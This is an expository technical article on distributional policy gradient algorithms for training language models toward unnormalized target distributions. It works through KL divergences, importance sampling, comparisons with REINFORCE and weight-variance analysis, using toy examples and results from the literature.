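# Distributional policy gradient algorithms for fitting language models to unnormalized targets

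## Unnormalized targets and the two KL divergences

A distributional policy gradient (DPG) algorithm trains a language model to imitate a chosen probability distribution over texts. The user specifies the distribution through a scoring function, which assigns every text a non-negative number. Although scoring a text is easy, generating texts in proportion to their scores is usually hard, so the model is trained to do this at least approximately. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) introduced the method in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* and tried it on short binary strings. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied it to the language model GPT-2 to impose requirements on each text and to correct demographic bias across many texts. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in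 *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a generalized version to train models that write machine-checked mathematical proofs.

### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, plus a special token that marks the end of a text. An autoregressive model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these along the way:

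a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here a is the original model, the pretrained model from which training starts, and xₙ is the end token. Including the end token makes the model a distribution over complete strings, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Without it, the product for "The cat" would be the probability that a text begins with those words, which includes every longer text that does. Provided that generation always ends, the probabilities of all complete texts sum to one because the next-token probabilities sum to one at each step. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that generation ends by forcing the end token at a maximum length.

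We can sample a text from such a model by drawing a token, appending it, and repeating until we draw the end token. We can also score an existing text by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it.

Now add a requirement on the whole text: it must contain a certain word, say, or compile as a program. A filter b gives a text 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. A toy case with only four possible texts makes the consequences easy to compute. Let A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 under a, and let only C and D pass the filter. Multiplying a(x) by b(x) gives the scores 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.01. They sum to 0.03, so they are not yet a probability distribution; dividing by 0.03 makes them one. In general, for any non-negative scoring function P,

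Z = Σₓ P(x) and p(x) = P(x) / Z

P is the unnormalized target, also called an energy-based model. The name comes from physics, where physicists write P as e to the power of minus an energy. Z is the partition function and p is the target distribution. In the toy case, Z = 0.03 and p = (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). With a filter, Z is the probability that a text drawn from the distribution a passes the filter.

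C is twice as probable as D under both a and p. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that filtering likewise preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two texts that pass. If a model makes the statement that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times as probable as the same statement about Africa, and both pass, the ratio is still 100 after filtering.

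### Why a score does not yield a sampler

Z is easy to compute by hand for four texts, but *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so the sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. Comparing the probabilities of two texts does not require Z, since p(x)/p(x′) = P(x)/P(x′). Khalifa and colleagues note that knowing Z would not by itself produce samples from p.

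To see why, try to generate from p one token at a time. Suppose the text so far is s and the candidate next token is t. For a filter target, Bayes' rule gives

p(t | s) = a(t | s) × Pr(pass | s, t) / Pr(pass | s)

The first factor comes directly from the model. Each of the other two is the probability that a text that begins this way will pass once *a* completes it, which is a sum over every possible ending. According to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), even finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires a sum over roughly |V|^T sequences, where |V| is the vocabulary size and T is the text length.

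Striking out bad tokens as they come up and renormalizing the rest enforces a ban on a word, but it gives the wrong distribution. Kim and colleagues use the example of banning "malaria". Under p, an opening about mosquitoes and the risk they bring becomes rarer, because many of its natural continuations contain the banned word. Striking out "malaria" when it comes up leaves that opening as common as before and changes only the continuation.

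Even a cleverer procedure probably could not compute the two sums quickly in general. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) construct a model that writes m random bits, which assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops immediately; otherwise it writes one more symbol first. The probability that a text has exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end token, is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Computing Z for a requirement as simple as a fixed length would thus count the solutions of an arbitrary formula, which is a #P-hard problem that nobody expects to solve efficiently.

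Kim and colleagues prove a stronger result about training: assuming P ≠ NP, there are an efficiently computable model and filter for which no efficiently computable autoregressive model has the distribution p. In their construction, each text states a logic problem and then a proposed solution, and the filter checks the solution. A model with distribution p would give a problem statement positive probability only if the problem had a solution, so one could use that probability to decide whether the problem has a solution.

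These are worst-case results, so they leave open how hard a particular everyday filter is. Kim and colleagues say only that they know of no exact method for banning or requiring a single word. Some requirements are easy to meet. For example, a model can condition on a given opening by starting generation from it. Blondel and colleagues show that every distribution over texts of bounded length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, so the right next-token probabilities for p exist, and the difficulty is in computing them.

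A filter target can be sampled exactly, if crudely, by drawing texts from a and discarding those that fail. This takes 1/Z draws on average per text kept, which is 33 in the toy case. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, where a 30-token text had to contain a given word, Z was 0.0023, so each text kept took about 435 draws on average. For other targets, the same approach needs a usable upper bound on P(x)/a(x), which may not be available. "Scorable but not samplable" is shorthand for targets whose exact samples are out of reach or take too much computation to generate routinely.

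Most work on DPG uses one of three forms of P, and Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) use all three in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. The filter target a(x)b(x) is for yes-or-no requirements, such as the absence of curse words. The target a(x)exp(r(x)/β) is for preferences that come in degrees. Here r(x) is a numerical score, often from a model trained on human ratings, and β is a positive number; the smaller β is, the more the score shifts the target away from a. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of training chatbots on such ratings, implicitly aims at this target when it maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that if r is a filter, the target approaches a(x)b(x)/Z as β goes to zero. The third form, a(x)exp(λ·φ(x)), is for requirements that can't be checked on a single text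 because they apply to the whole body of output, for instance that half of all texts about people mention a woman. Here φ(x) is a list of measured features of the text, and λ is a list of coefficients chosen so that the features have the desired averages under p.

### Forward and reverse KL

The policy π is the language model under training. Training it towards p requires a measure of how far off it is, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With natural logarithms,

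KL(p||π) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / π(x) )

where texts with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. KL(p||π), with the target first, is the forward KL; KL(π||p) is the reverse KL.

At the start of training π equals a. In the toy case the forward KL is then

KL(p||a) = 2/3 · log( (2/3)/0.02 ) + 1/3 · log( (1/3)/0.01 ) = log(1/0.03) ≈ 3.51

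The ratio p(x)/a(x) equals 1/Z for both passing texts. The same holds for any filter, so KL(p||a) = −log Z, which grows as passing texts become rarer under a. The reverse divergence, KL(a||p), is infinite because a gives A probability 0.90 and p gives it 0, which produces the term 0.90 · log(0.90/0).

A sampler can satisfy the requirement on every output and still be almost as far from p in forward KL as the original model a. Kim and colleagues required the word "amazing" in 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and built a sampler that forces the word in as the final token if it has not already appeared. The forward KL from p to this sampler was 6.06, compared with −log 0.0023 = 6.07 for a. The two values are close because the sampler gives the same probability as a to any text where the word appears before the last position, and p makes each of those texts 1/Z times as probable.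 The sampler puts almost all its weight on texts with the word forced in at the end, most of which are very improbable under p.

Some other policies for the toy case show how differently the two divergences treat errors:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.51 | infinite |
| Passes half the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.69 | infinite |
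| Almost always C | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.41 |

The forward KL is large when the policy gives too little probability to texts that are likely under the target. It rises less when the policy wastes probability on texts that fail. A policy that fails half the time but writes C and D in the right proportion has a forward KL of only log 2. The reverse KL is large when the policy writes texts that are improbable under the target, and it rises less when the policy omits texts. Omissions do still raise it, although *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, says that under reverse KL a policy can collapse onto one mode without penalty. If the policy never writes D, the term for D is zero, but D's probability has to go to other texts, and C then gets more than its share. The reverse KL is log 1.5 for a policy that always writes C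 and log 3 for one that always writes D. In general, a policy that covers only a fraction m of the target's probability, in the right proportions, has a reverse KL of −log m. Dropping half the target therefore gives a reverse KL of 0.69, while shrinking to a single text out of millions gives a much larger one.

Go and colleagues observe that both divergences would lead to p if some setting of the policy's parameters reproduced it exactly. Real policies fall short of this, so the choice of divergence affects which compromise training favours. According to Kruszewski and colleagues, minimizing the forward KL covers the whole target but puts some probability on bad texts, while minimizing the reverse KL gives precision on part of the target but loses diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why the reverse KL tends towards collapse when β is small. A model can concentrate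 on one valid text just by favouring one token at each position, whereas matching a filter target requires getting the proportions right at every point where valid texts branch. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

Forward KL also has a practical advantage when the target is a filter. The softmax, which turns a neural network's outputs into probabilities, never yields an exact zero. A trained policy therefore always gives failing texts some probability, so its reverse KL to the filter target stays infinite however good the policy gets, while its forward KL is finite from the first step. Reverse-KL training avoids this problem by softening the filter into exp(b(x)/β), which gives failing texts a small positive score.

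### Two identities

The forward KL is an average over texts drawn from p, and p is exactly what one cannot draw from. Importance sampling replaces it with a proposal q, any distribution that is easy to sample. For any function f of a text,

E_{x∼p}[ f(x) ] = E_{x∼q}[ (p(x)/q(x)) f(x) ]

The proof is to multiply and divide by q(x): Σ p(x)f(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x). The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. Re and colleagues state that q(x) must be positive wherever p(x)|f(x)| is.

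In the toy case with q = a, the weights are 0 for A and B and 33.3 for C and D. To estimate p(D) from samples of a, we average the weight times f, where f is 1 on D and 0 elsewhere. The expected value is 0.01 × 33.3 = 1/3, which is correct, but on average 97 draws in 100 have zero weight and contribute nothing to any estimate. If q never produced D, the estimate would be zero after any number of draws. The same method estimates the partition function Z, since the average of P(x)/q(x) under q is Z.

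The REINFORCE identity, named after a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, deals with a different difficulty. Changing the policy's parameters θ changes which texts come out, and sampling is not something one can differentiate directly. For any reward R(x) that does not itself depend on θ,

∇_θ E_{x∼π}[ R(x) ] = E_{x∼π}[ R(x) ∇_θ log π(x) ]

This holds because ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇log π(x), so Σ R(x)∇π(x) = Σ π(x)R(x)∇log π(x). In practice, one samples texts, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to raise each text's log π(x) in proportion to its score. The reward can be a black box. Since the probabilities sum to one for every θ, setting R(x) = 1 everywhere shows that ∇log π(x) averages to zero under π.

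However, Parshakova and colleagues warn that using P(x) as the reward and maximizing its expectation tends to put all the probability on a few sequences. In the toy case, the best policy would always write C, because P(x) is 0.02 for C and 0.01 for D. Rewarding the filter b(x) doesn't solve the problem. Policies that always write C, always write D or mix the two in any proportion all earn a perfect score, so this reward doesn't favor the two-to-one ratio in p. DPG keeps the form of the REINFORCE update but replaces the reward with P(x) divided by the probability of drawing x.

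## The DPG gradient and the original algorithm

Differentiating the forward KL gives the ratio of P(x) to the probability of drawing x. All gradients here are with respect to the policy parameters θ.

1. Write the divergence as KL(p||π) = Σₓ p(x) log p(x) − Σₓ p(x) log π(x). Training cannot change the first sum, which does not involve π. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy CE(p, π), so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount.
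2. Differentiate. Since p does not depend on θ, −∇CE(p, π) = Σₓ p(x) ∇log π(x). This is the direction in which to move θ. Ordinary supervised training on texts drawn from p would move it the same way on average.
3. Multiply and divide by π(x), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own texts: E_{x∼π}[ (p(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x) ].
4. Substitute p(x) = P(x)/Z and take the constant outside: (1/Z) E_{x∼π}[ (P(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x) ]. This is on-policy DPG.
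5. Multiply and divide by another proposal q(x) instead of π(x): (1/Z) E_{x∼q}[ (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x) ]. This is off-policy DPG.

Every quantity in the last two lines except Z can be computed for a given text, and ∇log π(x) is the same gradient that pretraining uses. The expected step is the same for every valid q, but the choice of q affects how noisy the estimate is.

Parshakova and colleagues drop the factor 1/Z because it only rescales the learning rate. A step of size α with weight P/q is identical to a step of size αZ with weight p/q. In the toy case Z is 0.03, so a learning rate of 0.1 with weights of 1 for C and D gives the same update as a learning rate of 0.003 with weights of 33.3. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, largely cancel the factor. This only works for a single target, because when every prompt has its own Z_c, dropping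 the constants changes the relative weight of each prompt.

### Algorithm 1

The 2019 paper uses the off-policy form in all its reported experiments. Its Algorithm 1 takes the scoring function P and an initial policy, here the original model a, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set both π and q to the initial policy.
2. Draw a text x from q and compute the weight P(x)/q(x).
3. Update θ ← θ + α (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x), where α is the learning rate. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of texts, leaving q alone.
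4. Compare π with q on a validation set. If π has the lower perplexity, copy it into q; otherwise keep the old q.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop and output π.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model gives the held-out texts more probability.

In the toy case, with q = a, the weight is 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D, so only 3 draws in 100 change the policy. Suppose π later reaches the probabilities (0.45, 0.05, 1/3, 1/6) and step 4 copies it into q. The weights of C and D both fall to 0.06 (0.02/(1/3) and 0.01/(1/6)), but half of all draws now change the policy. The average weight is 0.03 in both cases.

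The validation rule requires held-out texts from the distribution that P is meant to describe. Parshakova and colleagues had such texts because they had fitted P to a dataset. No such texts exist for a target built by applying a filter to GPT-2, so later work replaced the rule with an estimate of the KL divergence from p. Even when held-out texts are available, validation perplexity measures how close π is to the data, which indicates closeness to p only to the extent that P fits the data well.

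Parshakova and colleagues kept a separate sampling distribution q because the on-policy version, which they tried first, had difficulty converging, and they call it unstable in their poster for the paper. They write that this was "probably" due "in part" to the sampling distribution changing with every update, and compare it to the instability that led reinforcement learning researchers to develop methods such as TRPO and PPO, which limit how far a policy moves in each update. This explanation is a guess based on initial experiments, and the paper gives no measurements that would separate it from other causes, such as noise in the weights.

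### Why P/π is not a reward to maximize

On-policy DPG looks like REINFORCE with the reward P(x)/π(x), and it is tempting to conclude that it maximizes the average of that ratio. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show why it doesn't. The REINFORCE identity assumes a reward that does not depend on θ. For a reward R_θ that does, the product rule gives an extra term:

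∇ E_{x∼π}[ R_θ(x) ] = E_{x∼π}[ ∇R_θ(x) ] + E_{x∼π}[ R_θ(x) ∇log π(x) ]

DPG follows the second term and omits the first. When R_θ = P/π, we have ∇(P/π) = −(P/π) ∇log π, so the omitted term is exactly the negative of the term DPG keeps, and the full gradient is zero. Computing the average directly gives the same result. For any policy π that gives some probability to every text with a positive score, the average of P(x)/π(x) under π is Σ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σ P(x) = Z. This doesn't depend on π, so an algorithm that maximized this average would have no gradient to follow.

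The ratio is therefore a pseudo-reward, a multiplier that has to be recomputed whenever θ changes. In the toy case, C's ratio is 1 when the policy writes C 2% of the time and falls to 0.03 when it writes C two thirds of the time. D's ratio falls to 0.03 when the policy writes D one third of the time. When the policy writes C and D at these frequencies, every text it writes has the same multiplier, and the expected step is zero because ∇log π(x) averages to zero under π.

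An objective can still be reward maximization when its reward depends on θ. The usual objective for training chatbots on human ratings has the reward r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)), which depends on θ through the policy π. Differentiating this reward adds −β times the average of ∇log π(x) under π to the gradient. That average is zero, so the ordinary policy gradient is the full gradient. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximizing this reward minimizes the reverse KL to a(x)exp(r(x)/β).

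Parshakova and colleagues describe reward maximization as sampling at a low temperature, meaning from a distribution proportional to P(x) raised to a large power. Raising P to the tenth power, for example, turns the 2-to-1 ratio of C to D into 1,024 to 1.

### DPG and REINFORCE on the four texts

For a filter target, DPG begins by doing what REINFORCE does. At π = a, the ratio p(x)/π(x) is b(x)/Z for every text, so the expected DPG step is

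E_{x∼a}[ (b(x)/Z) ∇log π(x) ] = (1/Z) E_{x∼a}[ b(x) ∇log π(x) ]

which is the REINFORCE step with the filter as its reward, multiplied by 1/0.03 ≈ 33. With P in place of p, even that factor disappears.

To see what happens later in training, we can give each of the four texts one adjustable score and use a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The expected DPG step for the score of text x is then p(x) − π(x). The expected REINFORCE step is π(x) · (b(x) − m), where m is the probability that the policy's output passes the filter. The table gives both steps for the original model and for a policy that passes the filter almost every time but writes C nine times as often as D.

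| Text | π = a: REINFORCE | π = a: DPG | π = (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1): REINFORCE | π = (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1): DPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.0270 | −0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.0021 | −0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0194 | 0.647 | 0 | −0.233 |
| D | 0.0097 | 0.323 | 0 | 0.233 |

Under the original model, each entry in the DPG column is 33.3 times the corresponding REINFORCE entry. Under the other policy, REINFORCE's expected gradient is zero because everything the policy generates passes, while DPG shifts probability from C to D.

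REINFORCE would probably end up at a policy like this one, because it pushes up each passing text in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. If we follow its expected steps from π = a in tiny increments, C is about 31 times as probable as D when 90% of outputs pass. DPG also favours C too much initially, because its first steps point in the same direction as REINFORCE's. Its ratio of C to D climbs to about 4 to 1, then falls to a little over 2 to 1 by the time 90% of outputs pass. The ratio falls because DPG divides by π(x), which reduces C's weight as C becomes more common.

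The two methods' steps can also stay parallel for more than one step. At (0.45, 0.05, 1/3, 1/6), the DPG step is exactly twice the REINFORCE step for every text. The directions differ when the passing texts are no longer in the proportions they have under p.

Korbak and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Each of their six tasks set a requirement for every text, such as containing the word "amazing" (which about 1 in 10,000 of the original model's texts do) or having positive sentiment. REINFORCE quickly reached high pass rates, but it moved far from the original model and its outputs became much less diverse. DPG stayed much closer to the original model and kept its diversity, both within and between texts. We can't measure the proportions text by text here, as we can in the toy case, but the loss of diversity is what we would expect if a few passing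 texts had taken most of the probability.

### Fine-tuning on accepted samples

If q stays at a for the whole run and the target is a filter, DPG turns into a very familiar procedure. The weight is

P(x)/q(x) = a(x)b(x)/a(x) = b(x)

A text that passes has weight 1, so the update θ ← θ + α ∇log π(x) is an ordinary supervised step on it, while a text that fails has weight 0 and causes no update. The algorithm therefore samples from the original model, discards the texts that fail, and fine-tunes on the rest.

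Since the accepted texts are exact samples from p, this is supervised training on the target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes DPG as a whole as maximum-likelihood learning, and contrasts it with PPO, which minimizes the reverse KL.

The training objective depends on which model generates the accepted texts, though switching models may change only a single line of code. Fine-tuning on accepted samples from the frozen original model minimizes the forward KL to p. Drawing fresh samples from the current policy at every step and training on those that pass, without weights, gives the expected update E_{x∼π}[ b(x) ∇log π(x) ]. This is REINFORCE with the filter b as the reward, and it causes the drift towards C described above.

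If the proposal q stays fixed at a, most samples are wasted when passing texts are rare. Copying an improved policy into q produces more passing texts, but they may then need unequal weights. For example, if q produces C 90% of the time and D 10%, the weights P/q are 0.022 and 0.1. Each D then counts 4.5 times as much as each C, which corrects for q's bias towards C.

Parshakova and colleagues use the term "distillation" for supervised training on samples from p, however one obtains them. Its practical advantages over DPG are that one can train on the same samples many times and that supervised training is known to be stable. However, it requires samples from p, whereas DPG needs only the ratio P(x)/q(x) for each text it draws.

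### Earlier uses of the same gradient

The weighted gradient is older than DPG. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, trained a network to infer the hidden variables behind an observation. The joint probability of the hidden variables and the observation is easy to compute, but the hidden variables are hard to sample given the observation, so the joint probability acts as P and the inference network as π. They drew a few samples from the network (typically five), weighted each by P/π, divided the weights by their sum, and raised each sample's log-probability in proportion to its resulting weight. Apart from the division, this is on-policy DPG. Dividing removes the unknown Z but introduces some bias, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) notes disappears as the number of samples grows.

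Gu, Ghahramani and Turner (2015), in *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, used the gradient to improve the proposal in sequential Monte Carlo. This method builds up samples one time step at a time, periodically duplicates the promising ones, and works badly when the proposal is far from the target. They trained the proposal on its own weighted samples and remarked that the samples could also come from another sampler, which is the off-policy case. On a standard benchmark, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative) rose from 37 with the usual proposal to 77 with their best. They chose the forward KL partly because it tends to give spread-out proposals, which suit importance sampling.

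In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) built on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997 to train controllers for simulated robot arms. They fitted the controllers to their own past actions, each weighted by a transformed reward u. Unlike DPG, this method does not divide by the probability of the action, so each round's target is the current policy multiplied by u. With exact fitting, k rounds would give the initial policy multiplied by u to the power k, which concentrates on the best actions as k grows, whereas DPG's target stays fixed. For a yes-or-no filter b, the two methods agree, because b raised to any power is still b, and an exact first round would already reach p.

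Parshakova and colleagues cite none of these three papers. They arrived at the gradient from policy-gradient methods and applied it to whole sequences scored by an energy-based model. The word "distributional" in their title can also cause confusion, because in reinforcement learning it usually refers to modelling the distribution of a policy's possible returns, with the aim of maximizing them.

### The 2019 experiment on bit strings

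Parshakova and colleagues tested the algorithm on strings of 30 random bits, keeping only those that contained a fixed motif, such as 10001011111000. The policies were LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network, with a vocabulary of 0, 1 and an end symbol. The set-up is tiny, but they could compute the exact entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach.

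In the first stage of training, they trained an LSTM on between 500 and 20,000 strings to get the original model a, then built the target P(x) = a(x)exp(λ·φ(x)). The features φ recorded whether the motif was present and included four "distractors" with little or no bearing on it. The coefficients λ were chosen to make the features' averages match those in the data. In a run shown on the poster, the coefficient for a missing motif was −10.1, which divides such a string's score by about 24,000, so P penalized strings without the motif heavily but did not exclude them. In the second stage, they fitted a new policy to P, either with DPG or by distillation on samples from p. Because the features were bounded, they could use rejection sampling to draw those samples, which made distillation available as a benchmark for DPG.

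The table gives the average ratios over three motifs, two feature sets and two random seeds. The researchers measured cross-entropy, for which lower is better, on 5,000 test strings.

| Training strings | Cross-entropy: DPG / distillation | Motif frequency: DPG / distillation | Cross-entropy: DPG / original model | Cross-entropy: DPG / true entropy | Motif frequency: DPG / original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
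| 500 | 1.008 | 1.252 | 0.760 | 1.180 | 281.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.014 | 1.102 | 0.762 | 1.178 | 240.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.019 | 1.210 | 0.865 | 1.059 | 34.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.014 | 1.067 | 0.968 | 1.023 | 2.17 |
| 20,000 | 1.004 | 1.023 | 1.000 | 1.006 | 1.03 |

DPG's cross-entropy is worse than distillation's at every training-set size, but by no more than 2%, and its policies produce the motif somewhat more often. Both methods help most when data are scarce. With 20,000 strings, the original LSTM has already learned the motif, so both methods add almost nothing.

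The ratio of 281 has a very small denominator. A frequency can't exceed 1, so in at least one setting the original model must have produced the motif in fewer than 0.4% of its strings, or about seven in a sample of 2,000. A 14-bit motif appears by chance in about 0.1% of random 30-bit strings, so the original model had barely learned the motif, and a few strings more or less in the sample would change the ratio a lot. The poster's run is easier to interpret. The motif frequency rose from 0.045 to 0.959, and the cross-entropy fell from 0.56 to 0.47, compared with a true entropy of 0.45.

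Those cross-entropies are averages per symbol, which makes gaps look small. About 1.1 million strings contain the poster's motif, and choosing uniformly among them has an entropy of log(1.1 million) ≈ 13.9, or 0.45 for each of the 31 symbols. A 2% gap between DPG and distillation is then about 0.3 per string, so the two still match closely, although distillation gives a typical test string about 1.3 times the probability that DPG does.

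The 18% gap to the true entropy at 500 strings is larger, and it could come from either DPG or the target. Parshakova and colleagues checked this in two ways. They estimated Z accurately by importance sampling, computed the test cross-entropy of p itself, and found that the cross-entropy of DPG's policy was very close to it. They also tested DPG on a hand-defined target, uniform random strings with an exact motif filter, and the policy came very close to that target as well. So when the final policy was poor, most of the error probably came from a target built on too little data.

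This is good evidence that the gradient is right and that a neural network can follow it to a known distribution, but weak evidence about how DPG performs on language. Two symbols and 30 positions give about a billion possible strings, and sampling many thousands of them from a small LSTM takes little compute, so a rare motif is not a great obstacle. Distillation was feasible in every setting, so the experiment did not test DPG on targets that require it. For texts of hundreds of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the weights P(x)/q(x) can vary by many orders of magnitude, and the average over a batch can depend on one or two texts.

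## The variance of importance weights

We can calculate how unequal the weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x) will be from p and q. Since P(x)/q(x) averages to Z under every valid proposal, the average weight is always 1 and can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. The average squared weight, or second moment, can:

E_{x∼q}[ w(x)² ] = Σₓ p(x)²/q(x)

It is 1 when q equals p and larger otherwise. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of (w(x) − 1)² under q. Multiplying out the square gives E[w²] − 2E[w] + 1, and since E[w] = 1,

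E_{x∼q}[ w(x)² ] = 1 + χ²(p||q)

Because the mean weight is 1, χ²(p||q) is also the variance of the weights.

Dividing the number of draws N by the second moment gives the effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + χ²(p||q))

*Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) proves a bound that supports this definition. Suppose we estimate the average of some f(x) under p, where f lies between −1 and 1, and divide the weights by their sum so that we don't need Z. The mean squared error is then at most 4(1 + χ²)/N, the same bound that N/(1 + χ²) equally weighted draws would give. Since the squared error can't exceed 4, the bound is informative only when N is larger than the second moment, 1 + χ².

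A similar calculation works for DPG's gradient, which averages w(x)∇log π(x). If ∇log π(x) had the same length G for every text, the mean squared error of a batch's gradient would be ((1 + χ²)G² − |g|²)/N, where g is the true gradient. The noise therefore grows roughly in proportion to the second moment of the weights. Real gradients differ in length from text to text, so N_eff is only a guide. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes more generally that the effective sample size cannot fully describe how well importance sampling works for a particular f.

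### Rare words

For a filter target sampled from the original model a, a fraction Z of the draws pass and have weight 1/Z. The rest have weight 0. So

E_{x∼a}[ w(x)² ] = Z · (1/Z)² + (1 − Z) · 0 = 1/Z

and the effective sample size is NZ, which is the expected number of texts that pass. In the toy case the second moment is 33.3, and 100 draws are worth about three.

Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to include one of four words in texts of up to 40 tokens. They used batches of 258 texts by default and raised the batch size to 2,048 in a separate test. The table applies the 1/Z rule to the frequencies they list.

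| Required word | Frequency under a | Second moment | Expected useful texts in 2,048 | Batches of 2,048 with any | Batches of 258 with any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| amazing | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 87% | 23% |
| restaurant | 0.0006 | 1,667 | 1.2 | 71% | 14% |
| amusing | 0.00006 | 16,667 | 0.12 | 12% | 1.5% |
| Wikileaks | 0.000008 | 125,000 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Even the larger batch contains only about two useful texts for "amazing". For "Wikileaks", about one batch in sixty contains any, and the rest produce a gradient of exactly zero. These figures are for the start of training, when the policy still equals a, and they improve once the proposal produces the word more often.

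These frequencies are uncertain. Khalifa and colleagues list "Wikileaks" at 0.00008, ten times the earlier figure. They list "amazing" at 0.001, but 4,600 of the million texts they drew from GPT-2 small contained it. At the sampled rate, a batch of 2,048 would hold about nine texts with the word. Z is worth measuring before planning a run, because an error in Z changes the required number of samples by the same factor.

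### Small β

Now take the target a(x)exp(r(x)/β), again with a as the proposal. The weight is exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) under a. Suppose that the rewards of texts from a follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For such a reward, the average of exp(t·r) is exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t = 1/β gives Z, and setting t = 2/β gives the average of the squared weight before we divide by Z². Therefore

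E_{x∼a}[ w(x)² ] = exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²) / exp(2μ/β + σ²/β²) = exp(σ²/β²)

With σ = 1, the second moment is about 55 at β = 0.5 and e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, at β = 0.1.

The reason is that the two distributions barely overlap. Under p the rewards are also normal, with the same standard deviation but a mean of μ + σ²/β. At β = 0.1, a typical text from p scores ten standard deviations above the average text from a, and fewer than one in 10²² draws from a score that high.

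This result depends on the normal distribution's unlimited upper tail, which many real rewards lack. Go and colleagues used β = 0.1 in a sentiment task, with r(x) = log φ(x), where φ(x) is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. Then exp(r(x)/β) = φ(x)¹⁰, which never exceeds 1. If φ(x) were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for texts sampled from a, Z would be 1/11 and the second moment would be (1/21)/(1/11)² ≈ 5.8. In general, if P(x)/a(x) never exceeds 1, its square is never larger than the ratio, so the second moment is at most 1/Z.

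Agapiou and colleagues analyse a related case in which a one-dimensional variable replaces the text and the reward has a single smooth peak. In this case, the second moment grows only like the square root of 1/β. So a small β makes the variance very large if a few very rare texts have far higher rewards than the rest, but is fairly harmless if a reasonable share of ordinary samples already score near the maximum.

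Softening a filter does little to reduce the variance of the importance weights when the requirement is rare. With β = 0.1, the target a(x)exp(b(x)/β) gives a passing text e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the weight of a failing one. If the filter requires a word with frequency 0.001, the second moment of the weights is about 915, compared with 1,000 for the strict filter.

### Long texts

The weight of a text is a product of one ratio per token:

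w(x) = p(x₁)/q(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁)/q(x₂ | x₁) · …

If the tokens were independent, the second moment of the product would be the product of the per-token second moments. Agapiou and colleagues use this to show that the second moment grows exponentially with the number of independent coordinates.

Even a small difference between p and q at each token makes the variance of the weights large for long texts. Suppose that q makes two tokens equally likely at each position, while p gives them probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.39. The second moment of the weight p/q is then about 1.05 per token. This gives 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7 for a text of 40 tokens and about 17,000 for one of 200 tokens. A batch of 2,048 texts of 200 tokens would have an effective sample size of about 1/8.

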